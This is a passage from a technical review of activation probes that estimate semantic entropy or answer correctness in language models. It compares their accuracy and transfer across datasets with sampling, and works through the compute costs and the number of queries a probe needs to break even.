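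Suppose five training questions have entropies of 0, 0.33, 0.80, 1.61 and 2.03. The squared deviations from the group means total 0.84 for a threshold between 0.33 and 0.80, 0.41 for one between 0.80 and 1.61, and 1.46 for one between 1.61 and 2.03. The split falls between 0.80 and 1.61, where the total is smallest. The Canberra question gets the label "low", the same as a question with ten identical answers, even though three of its ten answers are wrong.

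A logistic regression trained on these labels gives the probability that the entropy is high, not the entropy itself. That is enough for a system that only has to decide whether to show an answer. Someone who needs to know whether the entropy is 1.2 or 1.8 would need a probe trained on the entropy values. The exact threshold seems to matter little, since Kossen and colleagues got similar results when they split the questions evenly between the two classes. Soft labels between 0 and 1 did not improve their early results.

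The probes were trained on 2,000 examples for short answers and 1,000 for sentence-length ones. For the summary results, the probes' input joined the hidden states of five neighbouring layers, which makes 20,480 numbers for Llama-2-7B. For long answers from Llama-2-70B, training questions with entropy between the 55th and 80th percentiles were also left out to separate the two classes more. This filter helped the entropy probe slightly but did not help a correctness probe.

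The researchers trained some probes on the last token of the prompt and others on the last token of the finished answer. A probe on the prompt would let a system decline to answer before generating anything. A probe on the finished answer adds little computation if the user wants that answer anyway.

### Predicting entropy on familiar questions

The study uses four datasets: TriviaQA, SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages), NQ Open (questions people typed into Google) and BioASQ (biomedical questions). The models had to answer without seeing the passages. At the end of a short answer, the probes separate high from low entropy with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model, dataset and layer. Later layers generally do better. Before the answer starts, the AUROC is slightly lower.

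When answers are full sentences, averaging about 100 characters instead of 15, probes more often work best on the network's middle layers. Kossen and colleagues suggest that the last layers mainly prepare the next token, which in a full sentence often has little to do with how uncertain the answer is.

One of the best results, the AUROC for Llama-2-7B on BioASQ, is probably misleading. It is very high even in the early layers, where one would not expect the model to have computed much about the answer. BioASQ is the only one of the four datasets with many yes-no questions, and if all the sampled answers to a question are "yes" or "no", the semantic entropy cannot exceed 0.69. Kossen and colleagues think the probe may largely be detecting the question type.

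This shortcut alone could produce a high AUROC. Suppose 30% of the questions are yes-no questions, all with low entropy, and 80% of the other questions have high entropy. A rule that scores every yes-no question 0 and every other question 1 would then have an AUROC of 0.84, even though it uses no information about the model's uncertainty on any particular question. Reporting the AUROC separately for yes-no questions and all others would show how much the probe adds beyond this rule.

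Kossen and colleagues also tested whether their probes respond to uncertainty or to superficial features of the question, by adding to TriviaQA questions a passage from which the answer is easy to find. With the passage, Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe had been trained only on questions without passages. Its predicted probability of high entropy was mostly around 0.9 without the passage and shifted clearly downwards with it.

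Because the questions stayed the same, this result is evidence that the probe does more than recognise difficult topics. However, adding a passage also makes the prompt much longer, which could itself have changed the probe's output. Adding an irrelevant passage of the same length would test this, since the output should stay high if length is not the cause. The study also gives two very different accuracies for Llama-2-7B on TriviaQA without passages, 26% here and 64.8% elsewhere, and does not explain the difference. Presumably the set-ups differed or one of the figures is wrong.

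### Transfer to another dataset

For catching wrong answers, how well a probe's score separates them from right ones matters more than how well it predicts entropy. On this measure, entropy probes and correctness probes perform about equally well in-distribution. Across the models and answer lengths that Kossen and colleagues tested, the average difference in AUROC ranges from 0.020 in favour of the correctness probe to 0.028 in favour of the entropy probe. This is a good result for the entropy probe, because it can be trained without an answer key.

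On datasets that the probes did not train on, the entropy probe is ahead for every model:

| Model | Answers | Entropy probe's lead in AUROC points (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | short | 10.5 ± 3.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini | short | 9.9 ± 2.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | short | 7.7 ± 1.3 |
| Llama-2-70B | short | 7.9 ± 3.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | long | 2.2 ± 0.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | long | 6.2 ± 1.9 |

The study describes its training procedure inconsistently. According to the captions of the layer-by-layer plots for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, each probe was trained on all the datasets except the one it was tested on. But the main text describes training each probe on one dataset and testing it on all the others. The appendix confirms the main text's description for the averages in the table, but does not cover the layer-by-layer plots. In the table, the score for a test dataset is the mean over the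 three probes trained on the other datasets.

A probe trained on a single dataset can easily learn something peculiar to that dataset. Training on several varied datasets might help both kinds of probe, so the table doesn't show how large the entropy probe's lead would then be. This matters for anyone who plans to use a pre-trained probe.

The two probes differ in their layers as well as their labels. Kossen and colleagues chose the layers for each kind of probe by its in-distribution performance, which for Llama-2-7B meant layers 28 to 32 for entropy and 18 to 22 for correctness. The layers where a correctness probe does best in-distribution may not be the ones where it transfers best. The layer-by-layer plots reduce this concern, since the entropy probe is ahead at various layers. They also show a particularly large lead on BioASQ, the dataset with the yes-no questions, so it would be useful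 to know the average lead without it.

Kossen and colleagues found that, even with this advantage, entropy probes detect wrong answers on new datasets less well than sampled semantic entropy and two other methods that also use ten extra answers. Sampling needs no training data, so a change of dataset does not affect it in the same way. *SEReDeEP* (2025), which builds entropy probes into a hallucination detector for systems that retrieve documents, cites a loss of about 10% in precision compared with sampled entropy.

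### Why entropy labels might transfer better

Kossen and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The first, mentioned above, is that entropy is a property of the model, while correctness depends on outside facts and noisy grading. As evidence, they show that on familiar data, probes predict high or low entropy considerably better than they predict correctness.

This evidence supports their explanation only weakly. A label can be easy to predict for reasons unrelated to the model's uncertainty, as the yes-no questions show. The researchers also chose the entropy threshold to separate the two classes cleanly, and they had no such choice with correctness labels. A probe trained on a label that is easier to predict on one dataset won't necessarily transfer better to another.

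The labels also differ in that an entropy label summarises ten answers, while a correctness label records whether a single greedy answer was right. If the model is equally unsure about two questions, its greedy answer may be right for one and wrong for the other, which gives the questions opposite correctness labels. Some of the entropy probe's advantage could therefore come from less noisy labels.

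In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a correctness probe with less noise of this kind. They generated 32 answers per question and trained the probe to predict the share that were correct. They then either disabled parts of the language model, or blanked out words in the question and restored the original hidden states one place at a time. Mostly the same interventions changed both the model's accuracy and the probe's output.

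Teplica and colleagues' results suggest that a probe trained on externally graded answers can also depend on how the model produces its answer. If so, "internal" entropy and "external" correctness differ less than the first explanation assumes. However, their experiments with restored hidden states left out questions on which the model was confidently wrong, where entropy and correctness differ most. They also cite earlier work in which probes of this kind performed poorly on new data, so averaging over many answers may not be enough to make a correctness probe transfer.

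The second explanation is that correctness probes learn cues specific to their training dataset. A probe trained on trivia might learn to predict that the model's answers are right for geography and wrong for sport. This would help on more trivia but be useless for biomedical questions. It would explain why correctness probes perform about as well as semantic entropy probes in-distribution but worse when the dataset changes.

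But an entropy probe could learn the same cue. If the model is bad at sport, its answers about sport probably vary more, so "sport" also predicts high entropy. The explanation still needs to say why entropy labels would lead the probe to learn more general signals. One possible reason is that a model can be uncertain in much the same way about any subject, while the cues that identify consistent mistakes differ between subjects. Kossen and colleagues did not test this.

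Some correctness probes transfer well, which also limits how widely the second explanation can apply. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) trains a small neural network to predict from hidden states whether a model's reasoning will end in a correct answer, so that the model can stop early when it won't. A probe trained on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, works almost as well on the much harder OlympiadBench as one trained there. The loss is slightly larger in the other direction. But both datasets contain maths problems, so this is a smaller change than from trivia to biomedicine.

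*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities* (2025) uses web searches to label which tokens in long answers belong to made-up entities, such as invented names, and trains linear probes on these labels. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the classifiers reach an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.71 for semantic entropy. The probes also detect wrong answers to maths problems, although their training labels concern only entities. External labels can evidently produce probes that transfer, at least when the labels are detailed and carefully checked. The study does not include an entropy probe trained on the same text, so it does not show that external labels transfer better than entropy labels.

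A more direct test would train three probes using the same layers and training questions. One would predict the semantic entropy of ten sampled answers to each question, another the share of those ten answers that are correct, and the third whether a single greedy answer is correct. If the entropy probe did better than the probe trained on the share of correct answers, that lead would have to come from what the label measures. If the two did equally well, any advantage of entropy over the single-answer label would come from averaging over ten answers.

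### Newer models

Kossen and colleagues' 2024 results are for models that are now old. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of probe on four newer models: Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 8B. All the probes use the hidden state before the answer starts. The researchers used 1,000 questions for each model and dataset, with 70% for training and 15% for testing. The table shows the AUROC for detecting wrong answers, averaged over the four models.

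| Dataset | Entropy probe | Correctness probe | Entropy of ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.745 | 0.801 | 0.826 |
| BioASQ | 0.723 | 0.721 | 0.760 |
| MedicalQA | 0.610 | 0.659 | 0.702 |

Here the correctness probe does better than the entropy probe, whereas the two were roughly equal in 2024. It is about five points ahead on TriviaQA and MedicalQA, a set of open-ended medical questions. The entropy probe does better in only three of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, all on BioASQ. Each test set has only about 150 questions, so single comparisons are uncertain, but the pattern is fairly consistent.

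Differences in training may have contributed. Phillips and colleagues trained on fewer questions than Kossen and colleagues did for short answers, and they labelled entropies "high" or "low" by splitting them at the median. If a model gives ten matching answers to more than half the questions, the median is zero, and a single differing answer is enough for the label "high". This could matter for Qwen3, which had zero entropy on many TriviaQA questions, including some it got wrong.

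The entropy of ten samples scores higher than the entropy probe in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, but the gap varies widely. For Gemma on BioASQ, sampling scores 0.777 and the probe 0.776. For Ministral on MedicalQA, sampling scores 0.772, while the probe scores 0.539, which is barely better than chance. A good result for one model is therefore weak evidence that an entropy probe will work for another, even on the same dataset.

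Phillips and colleagues also fed the outputs of both probes into a small logistic regression. This combination beats both single probes for all four models on TriviaQA, but for only two on MedicalQA and none on BioASQ. Averaged over the four models, it reaches an AUROC of about 0.82 on TriviaQA with one pass over the prompt, close to the 0.826 achieved with ten samples. On BioASQ and MedicalQA it reaches about 0.73 and 0.66, which is still below sampling. The combination also needs correctness labels, and the entropy probe's main practical advantage is that it doesn't.

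Phillips and colleagues also tested whether the scores could be used to control the error rate. They set a threshold on held-out questions so that the share of wrong answers among those shown would match a target between 5% and 30%. On TriviaQA, the entropy probe and sampled entropy both missed the target by about 8 percentage points on average. On BioASQ, the probe missed by 19 points and sampling by 11. For someone who needs a dependable error rate, the probe is much further behind sampling on BioASQ than you would expect from their AUROCs of 0.723 and 0.760.

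All of these tests are in-distribution, so they neither confirm nor refute the claim about transfer. They do make that claim more important, because on these models an entropy probe is hard to justify unless it transfers better to new data or correctness labels are unavailable.

### Other tasks and cheaper sampling

Semantic entropy can also be adapted to tasks where entailment between sentences is the wrong test. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) applies it to computer programs by grouping sampled programs that behave the same way, so two programs with different variable names can count as one answer. It then trains a logistic regression and a small neural network to predict whether entropy is high or low from hidden states taken before and after the model writes the program.

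*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Bayesian method to estimate semantic entropy and needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance. At that rate, about six answers would replace ten, so comparing a probe with ten samples now somewhat overstates how much sampling the probe saves. The same method could reduce the number of samples needed to label the probe's training questions.

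Entropy labels need no answer key, so Kossen and colleagues suggest building much larger training sets from questions written by another language model or from ordinary text. Users of a probe could also sample answers to a few hundred of the new prompts and train it on the resulting entropy labels, so that it would depend much less on transfer.

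## When training a probe costs less than sampling

Whether training a probe costs less than sampling depends on how many queries the probe will be used on and how many samples it replaces per query. It often replaces fewer samples than it seems to.

### The break-even number of queries

Suppose someone trains a probe on M prompts and samples K answers to each of them for the labels. Each sample costs s, fitting the probe costs F, and running it costs p per query. Training then costs MKs + F. Without the probe, they would draw N samples for every query, so each query the probe handles saves Ns − p. The probe has paid for itself after

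Q = (MKs + F) / (Ns − p)

queries. The costs can be in operations, seconds or dollars, as long as all of them use the same unit. If F and p are small compared with the cost of sampling, s cancels and

Q ≈ MK / N.

Piskorz and colleagues' smallest dataset has about 18,000 series with 100 samples each, or 1.8 million samples. If a probe trained on it replaces 25 samples per query, it breaks even after 1,800,000 / 25 = 72,000 queries. A probe that is trained on 256 prompts with ten samples each, and replaces ten samples per query, breaks even after 256 queries, because labelling a prompt and answering a query by sampling each take ten samples.

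N must be the number of samples whose accuracy the probe matches, which may differ from the number people usually draw. In tests by Phillips and colleagues, entropy probes were always less accurate than ten samples, so N = 10 is too high for them. If a probe is only as accurate as three samples, the break-even point rises from 256 queries to 853.

M should include every prompt with sampled answers, even those used in a test set or discarded. Piskorz and colleagues kept about half of the 134,400 series they generated, so counting the discarded ones would roughly double the 72,000.

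If the user wants to see an answer anyway, one of the N samples can serve as that answer, so the probe saves only N − 1 samples. With N = 10, this smaller correction raises the break-even number from 256 to 284.

### One probe for many datasets, or one for each

If D datasets each need their own probe, each dataset must receive more than MK/N queries before its probe saves samples. Say a company has 20 datasets and expects 10,000 queries on each. Drawing 25 samples per query takes 5 million samples. Training 20 probes the way Piskorz and colleagues trained theirs would take 36 million, so the company should sample instead. A single probe that worked on all 20 datasets would take 1.8 million, saving nearly two thirds of the 5 million samples.

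Training twenty separate probes on 256 prompts each, with ten samples per prompt, takes 51,200 samples, compared with 2 million for drawing ten samples on each of the 200,000 queries, so retraining is no longer a problem. Transfer between datasets therefore saves the most sampling when a probe needs many labels. When it needs few, transfer is useful mainly because someone has to notice that the data have changed before they can retrain.

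A probe for all 20 datasets may also need more training prompts than a probe for one. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* measured this for probes that monitor conversations. Probes for high-stakes situations learned about as fast per sample from a mixture of several kinds of conversation as from the kind in the test. Probes for whether a reply follows the user's instruction needed about five times as many samples from a mixture of six kinds as from the kind in the test, so pooling saved almost nothing over training on each kind separately. The high-stakes probes mostly stopped improving at 110 to 170 examples, while none of the instruction probes stopped improving before 350.

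### Operations

Piskorz and colleagues estimate that Llama-2-7B performs 14 billion arithmetic operations for every token it generates, two for each of its seven billion weights. At one token per digit, a five-digit number takes 70 billion. They estimate that their probe takes about 34 million operations for one statistic, such as the median, and 234 million for seven percentiles, but they count only one operation per weight for the probe. At two per weight, the probe takes about 68 million operations for one statistic, roughly a thousandth of the number needed to generate one sample.

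This comparison leaves out reading the prompt, which both methods have to do. The omission doesn't affect the difference between them, but it understates the total computation for each. The following rough calculation is not in the study. A series of 20 numbers with four decimals takes about 150 tokens, so reading it takes about 2.1 trillion operations, as much as generating 30 samples. A query takes about 3.9 trillion operations in total with 25 samples and about 2.1 trillion with the probe, so the probe saves a bit less than half. Compared with 100 samples, it saves about three quarters.

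Reading the prompts also adds to the cost of training. If reading one prompt costs r, the saving per query stays the same, because both methods read the prompt, but the labels cost M(r + Ks). With r = 30s, the numerical probe breaks even after 93,600 queries instead of 72,000. A probe trained on 256 prompts with ten short samples each would break even after about 1,000 queries instead of 256.

### Seconds, and why 100 samples take only twice as long as one

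The measured times look quite different from the operation counts. On one H100, a GPU (the kind of processor that runs most language models), Piskorz and colleagues needed 0.034 seconds for a median from the probe, including the pass over the prompt. Sampling took this long:

| Samples | 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | 1.59 | 1.71 | 1.83 | 2.35 | 3.28 |

The probe is 47 times as fast as generating one sample and 96 times as fast as generating 100. Generating 100 samples takes 100 times as many operations as generating one, but only about twice as long.

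Batching keeps the time for each extra sample low, at about 0.017 seconds in these measurements. The GPU has to fetch the model's weights from memory at every decoding step. When it generates a single sample, it uses those weights to compute only one token, and its arithmetic units are idle most of the time. When it generates 100 samples side by side, it fetches the weights once per step and computes 100 tokens with them. The samples can also share one pass over the prompt.

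The 1.59 seconds for one sample is oddly long. The probe's run, including a full pass over the prompt, takes 0.034 seconds, so the sampling time is enough for about 47 passes, but generating a number of five or six tokens needs only a handful. The program may have kept generating up to a fixed length, or spent most of the time on something other than the model. In either case, the probe's 47-fold speed advantage over one short sample could be much smaller with better-tuned software.

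How much batching helps depends on what else the GPU could be doing. If it would otherwise be idle, drawing 100 samples instead of one makes the user wait an extra 1.7 seconds and has little other effect. A busy server fills its batches with other people's requests, so 100 samples take up room that 99 other requests could have used. The number of operations is then a better guide to the resources used than the waiting time. A probe is also attractive when even 1.5 seconds is too long, such as when a program must decide which model should answer before anything appears on the screen.

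### An upper bound from the reported hours

Piskorz and colleagues report that generating the data for one scale took at most 10 hours and training one probe took at most 4. The following estimates are calculated from those limits and are not results from the study. If queries arrive one at a time, the probe saves about 1.8 seconds per query compared with 20 samples, so it makes up the 14 hours (50,400 seconds) after at most about 28,000 queries.

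This is lower than 72,000 because a lone query with 20 samples leaves most of the GPU's capacity unused, whereas the researchers presumably labelled their series in large batches. If the queries also came in bulk, 14 hours at the labelling speed would cover about 47,000 series with 100 samples each, or about 190,000 with 25 each. These larger numbers apply to someone who processes a large archive overnight.

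The limits also don't specify how many GPUs were in use, and the researchers' machines had either two H100s or four older V100s. If labelling and training each used two H100s, the 28,000 queries would become 56,000.

### Sampling error and the equivalent number of samples

To know what N should be, one has to compare the probe's error with that of a limited number of samples. If single forecasts vary around the model's mean with variance v, the sum of N independent forecasts has variance Nv. Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², so the average has variance

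v / N.

For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an answer is right, the variance v is μ(1 − μ), where μ is the chance of a right answer. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to calculate how many samples a given precision requires. Estimating μ to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 97 samples in the worst case, μ = 0.5, and estimating it to within 0.05 takes 385.

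On artificial series, the probe of Piskorz and colleagues predicts the true next value about as well as the average of 20 to 25 samples. This is the right comparison for someone who wants a good forecast, but not for someone who wants to know what the language model would forecast on average. The model's average is often wrong, and this error, which no amount of sampling removes, makes the difference between few and many samples look small.

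The published errors are enough to estimate the other number. Assume that the error of an N-sample average against the true value is B + v/N, where B is the error that would remain with unlimited samples. At 100 samples the error is 0.0555. The probe's error is 0.0562, which the average matches at 20 to 25 samples, so

v · (1/N − 1/100) = 0.0007, with N between 20 and 25.

This makes v about 0.018 to 0.023. Measured against the model's own mean, the error of N samples is v/N, and the probe's error is about 0.006. The two errors are equal when N is between 3 (0.018/0.006) and 3.8 (0.023/0.006). Rounding in the published errors widens this range to about 2.5 to 4.5. So for estimating the model's own mean, the probe is about as accurate as roughly three to five samples, not 20 to 25.

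The estimate assumes that the samples are independent, that the two published errors come from comparable test series, and that one average variance can be used for all series. It also treats the mean of 100 samples as the model's exact mean, which has little effect because the variance of that sample mean is only about 0.0002.

The same probe is worth three or four samples by one measure and more than 20 by the other because its deviations from the model's mean tend to be toward the true value. If those deviations were unrelated to the model's own errors, the probe's error against the true value would be about 0.0615, but it is actually 0.0562. The probe may be smoothing out some quirks of the model's forecasts. This helps when the probe is used for forecasting, but is undesirable when it is used to measure the model.

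The probe needs more queries to break even when N is smaller. Ignoring the cost of reading prompts, it breaks even after 72,000 queries with N = 25, 450,000 with N = 4, and 600,000 with N = 3.

### The same comparison for right and wrong answers

Results from Yang and colleagues allow a similar comparison for questions. They trained linear probes to predict, before a model answers a question, how often its answer would be right. They measured error with the Brier score, which here is the average squared difference between the prediction and the share of right answers among 100 samples. Another method is to draw a few answers and use the share that agree with the most common one as the prediction. The table compares the two methods for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model. Lower scores are better.

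| Questions | Probe | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.110 | 0.123 | 0.112 | 0.105 |
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 0.013 | 0.161 | 0.130 | 0.114 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.027 | 0.026 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.038 | 0.035 |
| AIME (competition maths) | 0.109 | 0.122 | 0.110 | 0.105 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 0.100 | 0.122 | 0.110 | 0.103 |
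| GPQA (difficult science exams) | 0.107 | 0.246 | 0.225 | 0.208 |

The number of samples needed to match the probe varies by dataset, even for one language model. It is between 10 and 20 on TriviaQA, below five on GSM8K and above 20 on MMLU. Across the three models that Yang and colleagues tested, the probe beats 20 samples in nine of the 21 combinations of model and dataset and loses to five samples in seven.

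The probe's large advantage over sampling on SimpleQA can be misleading. Olmo gets only 2% of these questions right, so a constant prediction of 2% would have a very low error. The probe can learn this low rate from its training labels, while agreement among samples overestimates accuracy whenever the model repeats a mistake. The probe's predictions barely rank the questions by difficulty (the rank correlation is 0.16). Adjusting the agreement score with the same labels would probably remove much of the probe's advantage.

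If someone can grade the samples, a probe is worth only about one sample on MATH-500. Estimating how often the model is right from a single graded answer gives an error of 0.035 for Olmo, 0.054 for Qwen3-8B and 0.024 for gpt-oss-20b, while the probes' errors are 0.037, 0.047 and 0.022. The same gpt-oss-20b probe beats agreement among 20 ungraded samples. People usually can't grade answers when a query arrives, but they can if the answers are computer programs with unit tests. In that case, replacing one test run with a probe saves very little.

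Yang and colleagues compare methods by the compute they use when running, arguing that training typically happens once while running compute keeps accumulating. That's reasonable for a service with millions of queries, but labeling the training data also takes compute. Sampling 100 answers per question to estimate how often a model is right took up to 24 hours on one GPU for each dataset. If each of the 7,473 TriviaQA training questions had 100 answers, a probe that replaces 10 to 20 samples per query would need to handle about 37,000 to 75,000 queries to save as many samples as its labels required.

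### Unfamiliar data lower the equivalent number

When the data change, the average of N samples still has a squared error of v/N, though v may be different, while a probe's squared error usually rises. The number of samples a probe can replace is v divided by its squared error, so if that error grows fourfold and v stays the same, the probe replaces a quarter as many samples. If the numerical probe's squared error rose from 0.006 to 0.024 and v stayed near 0.02, the probe would be less accurate than a single sample.

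A trained probe can do worse than random guessing on new data. Yang and colleagues applied the GSM8K probe for Olmo to TriviaQA and measured an error of 0.292. Guessing a random number between 0 and 1 has an expected error of 0.275, and agreement among five samples has an error of 0.123. The TriviaQA probe did much better on SimpleQA, with an error of 0.040, well below the 0.114 for 20 samples. A break-even calculation can therefore be far too optimistic if the probe was tested only on data similar to its training data. If a probe is less accurate than even a single sample, no number of queries makes training it worthwhile.

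### How many samples each label needs

The choice of K affects the break-even number directly, and 100 is probably more than a label needs. Noise in the labels partly averages out when a probe learns from many prompts. For a linear probe trained to predict a mean by least squares, the error that comes from having limited training data is roughly proportional to

(u + v/K) / M,

where v is again the variance of single samples and u is the part of the mean's variation that the probe can't explain. If samples were the only cost, one sample per prompt and as many prompts as possible would be best. With a cost of r for reading each prompt, a short calculation gives the best choice as

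K = √(v·r / (u·s)).

With v = 0.02 and u = 0.006 from the estimates above, and r = 30s, K is 10. The probe would then need about 29% more prompts to reach the same accuracy as with 100 samples each, but the break-even number would fall from about 94,000 queries to about 37,000. The real probe isn't linear, so the exact numbers aren't reliable, but using fewer samples on more prompts should still lower the break-even number when the probe predicts a mean. A probe for semantic entropy needs several samples per prompt, because a single answer always has an entropy of zero. Test prompts should also get more samples than training prompts, since noise in their labels makes a good probe look worse than it is.

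### Graders, access and new models

Grading answers for correctness at a cost of c per prompt adds Mc to the cost of training on M prompts. If a language model grades one answer to each of 256 prompts, at the price of five samples per answer, the labels cost as much as 1,536 samples, including the answers themselves. A probe that replaces ten samples per query then breaks even after about 154 queries. If a human expert grades the answers instead, at the price of 1,000 samples each, breaking even takes about 25,600 queries. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *From Signals to Transfer* that 128 to 256 labels can suffice, which is attractive when grading is cheap.

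A probe also needs the model's activations. These take little storage, since at two bytes per number, the numerical probe's 32,768 inputs come to about 1.2 gigabytes for 18,000 series. Access is the larger obstacle. A customer who gets only text from a provider would have to run an open model instead, which could easily cost more than the probe saves. Srey and colleagues tested a way around this by feeding the generated text to a second, accessible model and using a probe on that model to judge the text. Such a probe can estimate whether a claim is likely to be true, but it can't directly measure how uncertain the first model was.

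Updating a model changes its weights, even if the architecture stays the same, so a probe trained on the old version's hidden states may not work as well on the new version's. Training a new probe can reuse the prompts and answer keys, but it requires sampling and grading the new model's answers. Each probe must therefore break even before the next update. At 1,000 queries a day, a probe that needs 72,000 queries to break even takes 72 days, which is too long if the model changes every two months. A probe that needs 256 queries takes about six hours.

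It makes sense to test the old probe on the new model before building a new training set. A test on 200 prompts, with ten samples each, takes 2,000 samples and would show whether the probe's accuracy has collapsed. A probe on a separate model that only reads the text avoids some of this work, because that model's hidden states don't change when the model writing the answers changes.

Changing only the sampling temperature may take less compute. Yang and colleagues lowered the temperature to a half and a quarter of the recommended value for three models. On TriviaQA, the mean squared change in a question's chance of being answered correctly was 0.005 to 0.021, and the ranking of questions by that chance stayed nearly the same. Correctness labels can therefore often be reused after a temperature change. Entropy labels are less likely to be reusable, because lowering the temperature directly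 reduces how much the answers vary.

### Estimates from one pass, without a probe

A probe should also have to beat methods that use neither extra samples nor hidden states. The simplest uses the token probabilities that the model already computes while writing an answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, its probability is their product, 0.36. Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities because they have more factors. Kossen and colleagues, who include this method among their baselines, therefore average the logarithms of the token probabilities. In the example, that average corresponds to a probability of 0.71 per token.

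Estimating uncertainty from token probabilities takes almost no compute and needs no labels. But like entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning, it counts uncertainty about wording as uncertainty about the answer. It also requires a provider that returns token probabilities.

Scores such as entropy can be hard for a probe to beat in practice. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) uses a probe to predict how sensitive a language model is to shortcuts in physics problems. A predictor fitted to the model's entropy had an AUROC of 0.727, and the probe's was 0.033 higher. With only 135 families of problems, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.074 to 0.141, so the probe could be clearly better or somewhat worse. The paper recommends this kind of direct comparison as the default way to decide whether access to activations is worthwhile. Srey and colleagues tested pre-trained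 probes on new data against token-probability scores and methods that draw five samples, and no group was consistently the best.

Another option is to ask the model whether it can answer the question. Yang and colleagues did this and took the probability of "Yes" as the estimate. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, this had an error of 0.325, compared with 0.287 for random guessing and 0.116 for the probe. Asking gpt-oss-20b to reason about its chances and state a number worked much better, and beat the probe on five of seven datasets without any training. But writing out that reasoning takes about as much compute as generating an answer.

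*FLUE* (Gao, Gong and colleagues, 2025) imitates repeated sampling within a single pass. Neighbouring late layers of a language model often have similar hidden states. The method mixes these states many times with random weights and converts each mixture into next-token scores. If the layers agree, the mixtures barely differ and the method treats the token as certain. A small learned model then combines the tokens' uncertainties into a score for the whole answer, so the method still needs some training. Averaged over eight language models, it detects wrong answers better than sampled semantic entropy on three of five datasets and worse on two. For Llama 3.1 8B, it is worse on all five. Like probes, it needs testing on the model that will be used.

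### Sampling that stops early

The break-even formula assumes that the alternative always draws N samples, but sampling can stop early. A method could draw three answers, stop if all of them mean the same, and otherwise draw seven more. If a model gives its most likely answer 95% of the time, the first three agree in about 86% of cases, and the method draws four samples on average instead of ten. If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne, the first three agree only 35% of the time, and the average is 7.5.

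For a mixture of 70% easy questions like the one with the 95% favourite and 30% like the Canberra one, early stopping takes an average of about five samples per query. A probe trained on 256 prompts with ten samples each then needs about 506 queries to break even instead of 256, provided it is as accurate as the early-stopped samples. The Bayesian method in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, which needed 41% fewer samples, would raise the break-even number from 256 to about 434. If the person training the probe also uses the same method to label the training prompts, the savings cancel and the break-even number stays at 256.

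Stopping early loses some information. The model names another city three times in ten on the Canberra question, but in 35% of cases it would look completely certain after three answers. A stricter rule, such as requiring five matching answers, makes this less common but saves fewer samples.

Drawing three samples first, and seven more only if those disagree, can also be slower than drawing all ten at once. Going by the times that Piskorz and colleagues measured, a batch of ten takes 1.71 seconds, a batch of three takes about 1.6, and the next seven take roughly as long again. For the mixture above, about 29% of the questions need the second batch, so the average wait is around 2.1 seconds even though the model generates only half as many answers. The saved computation matters more than the extra delay on a busy server, but a single user with an idle GPU gets results sooner by drawing all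 ten at once.

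## Probes that predict whether the answer will be right

A correctness probe is a substitute for sampling many answers to a question and grading them to see how often the model is right. Training the probe also requires graded answers, and new questions usually have no answer key, so the probe is most useful if it transfers to them.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict their own success on a question without reference to a specific answer. According to Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, this worked satisfactorily but poorly on new tasks. Several newer studies test for the same weakness, mostly with much smaller probes.

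One graded answer per question is enough to train such a probe. Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly with probability μ, and the probe predicts p for all questions of that kind. The average loss is then

−μ · log p − (1 − μ) · log(1 − p),

and its derivative, −μ/p + (1 − μ)/(1 − p), is zero at p = μ. The best prediction is the success rate, even though every label is only "right" or "wrong". This holds if the graded answers are random samples, but not if they are greedy answers.

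### From trivia to other knowledge, and to maths

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used greedy answers and a very simple probe. They averaged the hidden states of all the questions the model got right (μ_true) and of all those it got wrong (μ_false). The difference between the averages, w = μ_true − μ_false, is a direction in the space of hidden states, and a new question with hidden state h gets the score

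score(h) = (h − m) · w / ‖w‖,

where m is the midpoint between the two averages. In two dimensions, if the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), then w is (2, 0) and m is (2, 1). A question at (2.5, 4) gets a score of 0.5, which puts it slightly on the "right" side. The score isn't a probability, so the researchers report AUROC.

For each of six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, they trained the probe on TriviaQA, using the hidden state at the last token of the question, and applied it to five other datasets. For comparison, they trained a classifier on a numerical summary of the question's text, without using the language model's internals. The table shows averages over the six models, calculated from the study's results for each model.

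| Test questions | Probe's AUROC (range over models) | Text classifier's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 (0.73–0.83) | 0.81 |
| Which country is this city in? | 0.84 (0.73–0.88) | 0.68 |
| When was this person born? | 0.75 (0.68–0.83) | 0.66 |
| Which country won this Olympic event? | 0.66 (0.59–0.77) | 0.61 |
| Simple arithmetic, such as 5 plus 2 | 0.83 (0.78–0.86) | 0.44 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 (0.50–0.60) | 0.57 |

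The text classifier is slightly better than the probe on trivia but much worse on most of the other datasets, so testing only on familiar questions would have favoured the method that transfers worse. The model's stated confidence is also usually a worse predictor than the probe, but for Llama 3.3 70B on simple arithmetic it has an AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.835 for the probe.

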